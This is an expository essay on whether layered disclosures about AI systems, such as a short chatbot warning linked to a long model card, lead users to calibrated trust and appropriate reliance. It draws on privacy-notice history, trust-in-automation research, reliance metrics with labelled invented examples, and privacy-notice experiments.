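# Do tiered disclosures about AI systems produce calibrated user trust?

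## What tiered disclosures are and what they are supposed to do

A tiered disclosure, also called a layered disclosure, describes one system in two or more layers that differ in detail, in intended reader, or in both. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions might show two sentences above the text box: "This assistant uses AI and can make mistakes. Do not use it in an emergency." Next to them is a link to a forty-page technical document. The two sentences are the short layer and the document is the full layer. A reader who got far enough into the document would learn how the developer tested the chatbot, how often its answers were wrong, and that it did much worse on medicine doses for children than for adults.

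A parent who asks a chatbot about a feverish child needs one fact from the forty-page document describing the system. Defenders of tiered disclosure expect it to help such users understand the system better than a single long document or no disclosure would. They also expect users to rely on the system's answers when they are right and not when they are wrong.

### Two forms of layering

In one form of tiered disclosure, all the layers are for the same reader, who chooses how much to read. Privacy Patterns' *Layered Policy Design*, an entry in an online catalogue of design solutions, describes this method for privacy policies. The designer starts with the points that users are most likely to read and nests further detail behind each of them. In the other form, different readers get different documents. Creative Commons copyright licences work this way, with a plain summary for people who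 want to reuse a photograph and a legal text for lawyers.

What counts as failure depends on the form. If the full layer is for ordinary users and none of them open it, it has failed. If it is for specialists, ordinary users may still benefit indirectly, because a journalist or a doctors' association reads it and passes on a warning. According to the computer scientist Cranor in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission made this argument for long privacy policies, which communicate badly with most consumers but can be used by regulators and advocacy groups. The imagined chatbot's disclosure mixes the two forms, because anyone can click on the link but the developer wrote the document behind it for engineers. Many real disclosures probably do the same.

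### From privacy notices to AI documentation

Privacy regulators and lawyers were the first to develop the idea of tiered disclosure. Companies began to publish privacy notices online in the 1990s, and the notices grew longer as data practices became more complex. According to *Ten steps to develop a multilayered privacy notice* (2007), by the Center for Information Policy Leadership, organisations wanted notices that were easy to understand and legally complete, but no single document could be both. The Center, a think tank at the law firm Hunton & Williams, had organised much of the work on multilayered notices.

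In September 2003 the world's data protection commissioners met in Sydney and endorsed a very simple first notice, limited to six topics, with a link to a detailed legal one, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog's *Familiar Concept of Multilayered Notices May Prove Helpful in NTIA's Multistakeholder Process* (2012). Australia's privacy commissioner had proposed the draft resolution, the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Improving the communication of data protection and privacy information practices* (2003), with co-signatories from France, Greece and several other European countries. In November 2004 the EU's data protection authorities accepted notices with up to three layers, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Avis sur «Dispositions davantage harmonisées en matière d'informations»* (2004). The short notice names who is collecting the data and why.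 The condensed notice adds the recipients of the data and the person's rights and choices. The third layer contains everything that national law requires, according to EDRi's summary in *EU model for proper privacy notification* (2004).

Two principles from Berlin shaped the European model. Each layer should give people what they need to make a decision at that moment, and regulators should judge legal compliance on all the layers together. The second principle gave companies a good reason to like short notices, since the full layer could include whatever the short one left out. When the EU replaced its data protection law with the GDPR, the same authorities again argued that layering helps resolve the tension between making notices complete and making them understandable, according to the National Law Review.

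Medical research separately arrived at a similar arrangement. The consent forms that study volunteers sign had become long, and in 2018 SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, complained that the writing of these forms had become "stagnant and overburdened with competing purposes". By then the US government had revised its rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires a consent form to begin with a "concise and focused presentation" of the information most likely to help someone decide whether to take part, though the form as a whole must still be sufficiently detailed. *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?* (2020) points out that regulators left the content of the summary open. In their *Draft Guidance* of March 2024, the Office for Human Research Protections and the Food and Drug Administration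 recommend a summary of no more than a few pages, with page numbers or hyperlinks to the fuller sections. Unlike a privacy notice, a consent summary comes with the full text, in a form that the volunteer has to sign.

AI documentation is now tiered in much the same way. A developer may put a one-line caution under a chat window and separately publish a model card or system card, which describes what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what risks the developer found. The United Kingdom's standard for recording algorithmic tools in government has a short tier for the public and a detailed one for specialists. But AI documentation has a harder task than earlier disclosures, because a chatbot's reliability changes with the question, while a company's privacy practices stay the same from one click to the next. Users therefore have to judge the chatbot afresh each time.

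### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system whose output may be wrong, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on that output. The standard account of how they are related is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. It borrows a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance if circumstances allow. An operator can trust a machine and still not use it, because there isn't time or because switching it on is more trouble than it is worth.

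Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) give an older and widely used definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See count that willingness as an intention, one step closer to action than their own definition. Later writers often confuse the two. For example, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, credit Lee and See with the "willingness" wording. This does little harm as long as writers keep both notions separate from behaviour. That distinction matters because people can rely more on a source they trust less. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems. The paper's explanation is that students based their trust on who they thought knew best, but social barriers kept them from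 turning to the experts. If that is right, a disclosure could change what people think of a system without changing how they use it.

Lee and See were concerned with accidents caused by too much trust in automation and benefits lost through too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation. Lee and See therefore made the goal a match between trust and performance. They defined calibration as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities", and credited the idea to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). Overtrust is trust that exceeds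 the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The corresponding errors in behaviour are overreliance (following wrong output) and underreliance (rejecting correct output).

Calibrated trust has to match a system's reliability on each kind of question, not only on average. Suppose the chatbot is right 95 times in 100 about adults' doses and 65 times in 100 about children's, and that users ask about both equally often. Someone who trusts it as 80 per cent reliable on everything is right about the overall figure but trusts it too little on adults' doses and too much on children's. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks functional specificity, because it reflects the system as a whole and misses the differences between its parts. They also describe poor resolution, where large changes in what a system can do produce only small changes in trust. The sentence "can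 make mistakes" helps with neither problem, because although it may lower a user's trust, it will do so for adults' and children's doses alike. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on showing lay users the limits of a model, likewise takes the aim to be that users recognise when a system is more or less reliable and adapt to it, whatever happens to their average level of trust.

For single answers, the goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers who use AI, defines the term this way for each output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that counting how often people follow a system does not distinguish agreement with correct advice from agreement with incorrect advice, so the count cannot measure appropriate reliance. According to *Trust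 Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, so an experiment with "trust" in its title may be an experiment on behaviour.

Lee and See also sorted the information on which people base their trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works), and purpose (why the designers built it). They add that people may need specific information about each of a system's functions to trust those functions to different degrees. The parent needs performance information about one narrow function, but designers move that kind of detail out of the short layer to keep it short.

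### The chain from notice to reliance

The full layer protects the child only if the parent notices the two sentences, opens the link, reads as far as the passage on children, understands it, remembers it on the night of the fever, and sees that the question on the screen is the kind the passage covers. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) gives a similar list for computer security, where designers depend on people to heed warnings. The list is based on a model from research on warnings, and runs from noticing a message and attending to it, through understanding it and knowing what to do about it, to remembering it and transferring it to the right situation. Cranor did not mean it as a strict sequence, because people skip and repeat steps. Layering adds opening the message, which is not a separate step on her list.

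A message can fail because people don't notice it. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never looked for the browser's lock icon, and she warns that people stop seeing what they see often. People can also understand a message without knowing what to do about it. Everybody understands "can make mistakes", but the parent can't tell from it what to do. The last steps, remembering a message and working out when it applies, are easier if it appears at the moment of danger than if people read it once, at sign-up.

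Small losses at each of the six steps compound. If four in five people got through each step, only about 26 per cent would get through all six (0.8 to the sixth power). The four-in-five figure is illustrative and is probably too high for some steps.

Each kind of study covers its own stretch of the chain, and a good result on one stretch says little about the others.

| Kind of study | What it mainly measures | What it leaves out or takes for granted |
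|---|---|---|
| Layered and shortened privacy notices | Opening, reading, understanding | Remembering and applying |
| Medical consent forms | Understanding | Opening, since the volunteer receives the whole form |
| Statements made before people use an AI system | Trust and reliance | Noticing and opening, since the researchers present the text |
| Explanations attached to single outputs | Applying information to the case in hand | Remembering, since the information sits beside the output |
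| Explanations on demand | Opening, then applying | Remembering |
| Notices that AI was used | Trust | Applying, since the notice has little in it about reliability |
| Public two-tier records | Whether organisations publish the layers at all | Everything the reader does |

### Two rival expectations

Supporters expect tiered disclosures to help because most people will spend a few seconds on a notice, while a small number will spend an hour. A single document is either too long for the first group or too thin for the second. Layers can suit both, provided that the short layer is enough for an ordinary decision. Even if hardly anyone opens the full layer, it gives regulators and journalists something to check, and an organisation that has to write down its error rates may take more care over them.

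The early evidence for this view mostly concerned people's preferences. The Center for Information Policy Leadership cites research in four places, from Hong Kong to the United States, in which consumers preferred condensed notices to longer ones, and reports that the US Postal Service adopted the format that scored highest in a survey of public trust. From this the Center concluded that "multilayered notices easily build consumer trust". That was a selling point for companies, but building trust is different from calibrating it. A notice that raises trust equally in a good chatbot and a bad one will lead users of the bad one to rely on it too much.

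Sceptics expect disclosure to be a ritual in which the public sees the organisation go through the motions of openness and users learn nothing. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Cranor argues that US industry had reduced privacy protection to "notice and choice", so that a company had done its part if it published its practices, whether or not anyone read them, and offered some kind of option. She calculates that a person who read the policy of every website she visited, once a year, would spend 244 hours on it. Layers were meant to relieve that burden, but a reader of the short layer cannot see what it leaves out. In user tests by Cranor and her colleagues, people could not tell when they needed to click through to the full policy. The organisation itself decides what goes on top, and even the Center's guide warns that leaving a surprising practice out of the upper layers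 might look like deliberate deception.

Cranor is only partly sceptical. She thinks standardised notices may well be necessary, but that they will keep failing users without workable choices and enforcement. Low readership figures do not prove the sceptics right either, since a short layer might be effective on its own.

Supporters and sceptics of tiered disclosures can agree that few people open the full layer and that many like the short one. They disagree about whether the notice changes how a parent treats the system's answers. Supporters expect a parent who has seen it to be more cautious about an answer on a child's dose than one on an adult's. Sceptics expect the parent to feel informed, and perhaps more trusting, but to be no better at judging which answer needs more caution.

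## How calibrated trust is measured

To find out whether a notice calibrates trust, researchers have to compare how well a system performs with how much people trust it or rely on it. They can ask people how much they trust the system or watch what people do with its advice. The two methods often give different results, and neither shows calibration by itself.

### Asking people how much they trust a system

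In a trust questionnaire, people rate statements about a system and the researcher combines the ratings into a score. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", each rated on a seven-point scale. Many questionnaires exist, and some are sound, but according to Razin and Feigh (2023) they vary widely in how well they have been validated. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, describes how McGrath and colleagues tested an established twelve-item scale on current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both scales changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

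Even a sound trust scale doesn't use the same units as accuracy. If a user rates their trust in a chatbot at 5 out of 7 and the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, nobody can tell from those figures whether the user trusts it too much. Some researchers have still compared trust ratings with a system's fixed reliability. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues doubt that this works, partly because a system's appearance also affects how people rate it.

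A better method is to vary a system's reliability and see whether users' trust ratings follow. Mehrotra and colleagues describe one experiment in which participants worked with systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and another in which reliability fell from 100 per cent to 67, then 50, then zero. This method shows whether trust moves in the right direction, but not whether it reaches the right level. Someone who rates their trust in a nearly perfect system 2 out of 7 and in a perfect one 3 has moved in the right direction but still trusts both far too little.

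For this reason, many simple tests of a notice cannot show calibration. If everyone in a study uses the same chatbot, and those who see a warning rate it 4 instead of 5, researchers cannot tell whether the warning made their trust better calibrated or only lowered it. For the medical chatbot, they would need separate ratings for adults' and children's doses, and would have to check whether the warning increased the difference between the two ratings.

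A single scale from distrust to trust may also be too simple. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, draw on psychologists who treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions. On this view, a person can be high on both, hopeful about what a system can do and watchful for its mistakes. A good limitation disclosure might produce this combination, but a single scale would record it as a middling score. Visser and colleagues concede that researchers have rarely tested the two-dimensional view empirically.

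### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Researchers have measured attitudes more often than behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of the papers in their review measured appropriate trust through people's own reports, about 26 per cent through behaviour, and nearly 20 per cent through both. The remaining papers were theoretical. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis reviewed only papers that measured behaviour. Of these 22 papers, 20 also collected ratings, most often of people's confidence in their own decisions. Twenty of the 22 tested mainly lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, so even the behavioural evidence is a weak guide to how a doctor or a worried parent would act.

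Experiments also use the word "trust" to mean different things. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two examples. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which they followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions and measured trust with a survey. Explanations increased "trust" in the first experiment and had no effect on it in the second, but the results do not conflict, because the first measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, found that researchers often do not build a definition of trust into their experiments, which can lead them to claim too much.

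*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues cite an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

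The gap fits Lee and See's account, in which circumstances such as a lack of time can keep people from relying on a system they trust. People's confidence in their own judgement and the risk involved also matter. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

Even when people's behaviour does follow their trust, they may not rely on the AI at the right times. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept correct advice when they had been wrong, but also more likely to accept wrong advice when they had been right. The effects were small, but they are consistent with trust making people more willing to follow advice in general without making them better at judging it.

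### Counting agreement and switches

Most behavioural studies now use a two-step design. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of the 22 papers it covers used this design.

In an invented example, a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a dose is safe, first alone and then with a chatbot's answer on the screen. The chatbot is right on 80 questions and the user alone on 60. Both are right on 50, only the chatbot on 30, only the user on 10, and neither on 10. Because each question has only two possible answers, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right, which happens on 40 questions. Suppose that, with no disclosure, the user keeps every answer the chatbot shares and switches to the chatbot's answer in half of the disagreements of each kind. The user then makes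 15 of 30 possible good switches and 5 of 10 possible bad ones. The final score is 70, consisting of 50 shared correct answers, 15 good switches, and 5 correct answers that the user kept.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the two commonest counts:

- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers. Here it is 80 ÷ 100, or 80 per cent.
- Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements. Here it is 20 ÷ 40, or 50 per cent.

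For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of one half. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that none of the three formulas includes the correct answer, so they only measure how much people rely on the AI.

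One remedy is to count agreement separately for right and wrong advice, but this can still mislead. The user in the example ends up agreeing with 65 of the chatbot's 80 right answers (81 per cent) and 15 of its 20 wrong ones (75 per cent). The difference comes entirely from questions on which the two had agreed from the start. When they initially disagreed, the user switched at the same rate whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so the difference does not show that the user could tell right advice from wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that researchers cannot infer reliance from cases of initial agreement, since the person may have kept to an independent judgement.

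### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues drop the cases of initial agreement and calculate two shares from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

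Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. With no disclosure, the user in the example scores 15 ÷ 30 on the first and 5 ÷ 10 on the second, or 0.5 on both.

Adding a reassuring notice (Notice A) to the example raises switching to 80 per cent in both kinds of disagreement. Adding a notice that explains where the chatbot tends to fail (Notice B) instead leads to 21 good switches and only 2 bad ones.

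| Condition (invented figures) | Good switches, of 30 | Bad switches, of 10 | Final score | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 15 | 5 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| Notice A | 24 | 8 | 76 | 80% | 20% |
| Notice B | 21 | 2 | 79 | 70% | 80% |
| Always following the AI | 30 | 10 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect discrimination | 30 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 100% |

Notice A would look like a success in many studies because users follow the chatbot more and get six more answers right. But they are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They gain because the chatbot is right in three quarters of the disagreements, so an extra switch to its answer is more likely to help than hurt. Schoeffer and colleagues show that in any yes-or-no task where an AI does better than chance, users who cannot tell right advice from wrong will still raise their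 expected accuracy by following it more often. If the AI is 70 per cent accurate, such users raise their expected accuracy from 50 to 66 per cent by following it in 90 per cent of cases instead of 50.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The experiment found no sign that explanations affected people's response to right and wrong advice differently, and the paper warns against taking the higher score to mean that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

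Subtracting the rate of bad switches from the rate of good ones gives a simple measure of discrimination. The result is zero with no disclosure (50 minus 50) and zero with Notice A (80 minus 80), but 50 points with Notice B (70 minus 20). The same subtraction leads to a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, people switched in 30 per cent of the cases where switching would have helped and 28 per cent of those where it hurt, so they were mostly reluctant to switch at all. Schemmer and colleagues took this group's relative self-reliance of 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the switching rates were 39 and 31 per cent, which suggests a little discrimination.

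Notice B is the only notice that improves discrimination, but its users score one point lower than people who always follow the chatbot. They keep 8 correct answers of their own but reject 9 correct ones from the chatbot. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who do better with the AI than either the person or the AI does alone, and Notice B doesn't meet that standard. The standard seems too strict for testing a disclosure, since it depends on how good the AI is compared with the user as well as on what the user learned. Still, if all mistakes are equally serious, advising users to always follow the chatbot would work slightly better than Notice B.

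The relative measures also have weaknesses. They can rest on very few cases. Each participant in the hotel-review experiment saw 16 reviews, 8 of them with wrong advice, so someone who was right about half the time had about four chances to show self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the two-step design may lead people to stick to the answer they have already given, which could explain why so few switched. And many users have no first answer. For example, a parent usually asks a chatbot about a dose because they don't know it.

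Schoeffer and colleagues offer a measure that doesn't require people to give an answer before seeing the AI's. They calculate the lowest and highest scores possible given how often a person follows the AI, then see where the actual score falls in that range. With no disclosure, the user in the example agrees with the chatbot 80 times, so the score could be anywhere from 60 to 100, and the actual score of 70 is a quarter of the way up. With Notice A the range is 72 to 88, and 76 is again a quarter of the way up. With Notice B the range is 63 to 97, and 79 is nearly halfway. The measure therefore distinguishes the two notices, as the switching rates do, and researchers could use it in studies where people see the AI's answer immediately.

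### Separating the wrong amount of reliance from the wrong cases

All these measures grade people by how each case turned out. Suppose an AI is right 95 times in 100 and shows no sign of error on a case it gets wrong. By the usual definition, a person who follows it on that case has overrelied, even though following it was the sensible choice. Fok and Weld, who call the usual definition vague in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), have argued for grading people by their strategy, meaning whether they followed whichever source was more likely to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a method of calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024).

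They begin with a reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. They then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely each source is to be right. The comparison uses four scores:

- The baseline is the rational decision-maker's score if she must choose one source and follow it in every case. In the example this is the better of 60 and 80, so 80.
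- The benchmark is her score if she can choose afresh in each case. If the information on the screen is enough to separate all the good switches from the bad ones, this is 90.
- The constrained benchmark is her best possible score if she must follow the AI as often as the real user does, but can choose the cases.
- The actual score is what the real user achieves.

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here 10 points, is the most that anyone can gain by combining the two sources. Guo and colleagues use it as their unit:

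- Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)
- Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the drop in score from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it in the wrong cases. With no disclosure, the user switches to the chatbot's answer 20 times. A rational decision-maker with 20 switches would switch only when the chatbot was right and score 80 (50 shared answers, 20 good switches and 10 answers kept). The user loses 10 points by switching too rarely and another 10 by choosing the wrong cases.

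| Condition (invented figures) | Reliance level | Actual score | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 50% | 70 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Notice A | 80% | 76 | 88 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Notice B | 57.5% | 79 | 83 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Always following the AI | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |

The best reliance level in the example is 75 per cent, because the chatbot is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. Notice A brings users close to that level but doesn't help them choose when to rely on the chatbot. Notice B greatly improves that choice but leaves users too cautious. A designer would therefore try to fix Notice A by saying where the chatbot fails, and Notice B by adding that the chatbot is usually right when it and the user disagree.

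Discrimination loss depends on users' reliance level as well as their ability. Blind followers have no discrimination loss because a person who always switches has no cases left to choose between. Notice A raises the loss slightly, although users' ability has not changed, because good choices are worth more when the reliance level is nearly right.

The result also depends on what the user can see. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern that people can learn. If all the chatbot's errors were random, even the rational decision-maker could do no better than follow it every time. The benchmark would fall to 80, and there would be nothing to gain from discrimination. Errors on children's doses are systematic. The rational decision-maker already knows about them, and the parent can learn about them from a disclosure.

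Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve their scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably exaggerates the size of that loss because it treats every outcome in the data as predictable from the question, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

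Their reanalysis of Lai and Tan's hotel reviews is more relevant to disclosure. People who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw the important words highlighted, but a smaller discrimination loss. But the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' judgement. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, so the two-step design affects the results.

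The framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, and it does not separate misjudging the AI from misjudging oneself. Guo and colleagues suggest, based on the law school results, that designers should tell people when an AI's recommendations tend to be right and focus less on explaining how it reaches them.

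## Experiments on layered and shortened privacy notices

Experiments on privacy notices cover the early steps from notice to reliance. In most of these experiments, readers learned some of the information in the short layer and little else.

### A test of layered policies on 749 people

For *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave 749 internet users one privacy policy each between August and December 2008 and asked them questions about it. The policies came from six companies, all of which the researchers renamed "Acme" so that reputations would not affect the answers. Each policy appeared in its original prose and in a standardised format called Privacy Finder, which turned a machine-readable version into a bulleted report with uniform wording. Microsoft and IBM also had layered policies, in which the short layer was one screen of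 text under standard headings. The researchers built a third for the publisher O'Reilly, following the Center for Information Policy Leadership's guide. This made 15 versions, with about 50 readers each.

Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "the policy does not say", so guessing would be correct 33 per cent of the time. The table shows results on two questions for the three companies whose policies came in all three formats, with the correct answer in brackets.

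| Question and company | Conventional prose | Standardised | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? Microsoft | 96% (yes) | 98% (yes) | 86% (yes) |
| Does the site use cookies? IBM | 86% (yes) | 91% (yes) | 69% (yes) |
| Does the site use cookies? O'Reilly | 100% (yes) | 94% (yes) | 80% (yes) |
| Is there a link for opting out of marketing email? Microsoft | 33% (no) | 91% (yes) | 18% (yes) |
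| Is there a link for opting out of marketing email? IBM | 29% (no) | 71% (yes) | 19% (no) |
| Is there a link for opting out of marketing email? O'Reilly | 93% (yes) | 79% (yes) | 92% (yes) |

The question about cookies was easy because every full policy used the word. Readers of layered policies still did worst, averaging 78 per cent correct. IBM's short layer mentioned only that people could turn off cookies in their browser, so readers had to infer that the site used them or click through to the full policy.

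The opt-out figures are harder to compare, because the companies had put different information into different versions. Readers of Microsoft's prose policy had to notice that it had no opt-out link, while readers of its layered policy had to find one, so the 33 and 18 per cent come from different tasks. Prose and layers can be compared more fairly for IBM, where the answer was "no" in both versions, and for O'Reilly, where it was "yes" in both. Readers of IBM's layered policy did worse than readers of its prose policy, but O'Reilly's two groups did equally well. O'Reilly's short layer included the opt-out text, while Microsoft's had only a link labelled "Web form", which readers had to click to learn what it was for.

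Participants also answered a harder question about whether the company could use customers' phone numbers for telemarketing. Readers of layered policies took 5.7 minutes on average and got 28 per cent right, which is worse than guessing. Readers of conventional prose took 8.2 minutes and got 39 per cent right. Some policies were so vague that "does not say" was a defensible answer. When McDonald and colleagues counted it as correct, this was the only question for which they changed their conclusion about whether the formats differed significantly. On a fourth question, about sharing email addresses, the formats did not differ significantly.

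McDonald and colleagues inferred from the pattern of wrong answers that few people went past the first page of the layered policies, and O'Reilly's opt-out result fits this well. Participants had more reason to click than an ordinary visitor, because they were looking for specific answers and had a chance at a gift certificate for taking part. Yet people who read layered policies were more likely to agree that theirs was "easier to understand than most policies", with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 against 4.4 for the other two formats. They were no more confident than other readers that they had understood it.

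### How many people open the full layer

Field evidence on whether people open terms and notices comes mainly from studies of contracts. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of more than 90,000 US households and found that only one or two in a thousand people shopping for software opened a licence agreement, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019). The Team, a British group that applies behavioural science to public policy, found no similar field study of privacy policies.

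The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six randomised experiments with 7,953 people in the UK, using mock websites. In one experiment, people shopped for pet insurance on a site with a short summary of its privacy policy and a link to the full one. Only 186 of 1,867 people, about 10 per cent, opened the link. Participants knew they would be asked questions afterwards and would earn roughly 10 pence for each correct answer. The payment probably made them more likely to click than real shoppers, although real shoppers have their own data at stake.

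Designers can get more people to open a privacy policy. On a mock sign-up page for a shop, about 16 per cent of people opened the policy when the link had ordinary wording, and about 33 per cent did when it carried a green tag reading "5 min read". A warning that this was the last chance to read the policy before signing up raised the rate by about 7 percentage points. The developer of the imagined medical chatbot could not honestly put a five-minute tag on a forty-page document, and the Team did not know whether a 15-minute tag would put people off.

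Getting more people to open the policy did not reliably improve understanding. The version with the "5 min read" tag raised comprehension scores by 13.7 per cent. Another version, which addressed people by name and told them they were in control of their data, barely increased the number who opened the policy but raised scores by 22 per cent. The Team could not explain this. Scores also differed between versions among people who had never opened the policy, though nothing on the page could have helped them answer the questions, so chance may be part of the explanation.

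Privacy labels for phone apps are a newer example of a layered notice. Since 2020 Apple has shown a compact label for apps in its store, with a link to a detailed version, and Google introduced its own labels soon afterwards. Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Expandable-Grid Designs to Make iOS App Privacy Labels More Usable*, report from earlier studies that few people know about these labels or use them. A label can therefore fail before users decide whether to open the detailed version.

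### The short layer decides what most readers know

If one reader in ten opens the full layer, whoever writes the short layer decides what the other nine can learn. Suppose that 1,000 parents use the medical chatbot and the warning about children's doses is in the forty-page document. If 100 of them open it and half of those find and understand the warning, 50 parents will have understood it. Doubling the opening rate would raise that number to 100, while moving the warning into the short layer would raise it to 500, even if half of all parents ignored or misunderstood it. The opening rate comes from the pet insurance experiment, and the other figures are illustrative.

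A short layer can also reduce what people learn from the rest of a document. In another of the Behavioural Insights Team's experiments, people read the terms of a mobile phone contract. One group saw the original 1,440 words, another saw a 700-word version, and a third saw the 700-word version with a seven-point summary table above it. People who saw the table scored 7.3 per cent higher on the five test questions about points in the table, but 6.9 per cent lower on the other three. The full terms were on the same page, so they could find the other answers without clicking on anything. Apparently the table made some readers feel that they could stop reading.

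Overall, people who saw the table understood no more than people who read the original terms, but they were more confident that they had understood, and they trusted the company more. Shortening the terms by half without adding a table also raised confidence and left comprehension unchanged. The Team advises caution with secondary results like these because it made many comparisons, and some differences will have arisen by chance.

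In another experiment from the same series, a summary improved comprehension. People buying a T-shirt saw either just a link to the terms and conditions or the link plus four key terms on the page. Those who saw the summary answered about 4.6 of 8 questions correctly, compared with 3.4 for those who didn't, and did no worse on the terms it left out. The two experiments' results probably differ because the shoppers' full terms were behind a link whether or not they saw a summary. If few people were going to open them, a summary could not distract many readers from them. On this reading, a short layer is clearly useful where people would otherwise read nothing, and riskier where they would otherwise read some of the full text.

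One version in the pet insurance experiment hid the seven key points behind headings that expanded when clicked. People scored 8.2 per cent lower on those points than when the same information appeared as an ordinary paragraph, though the difference was only weakly significant. The Team attributed the lower scores to the effort of clicking seven times.

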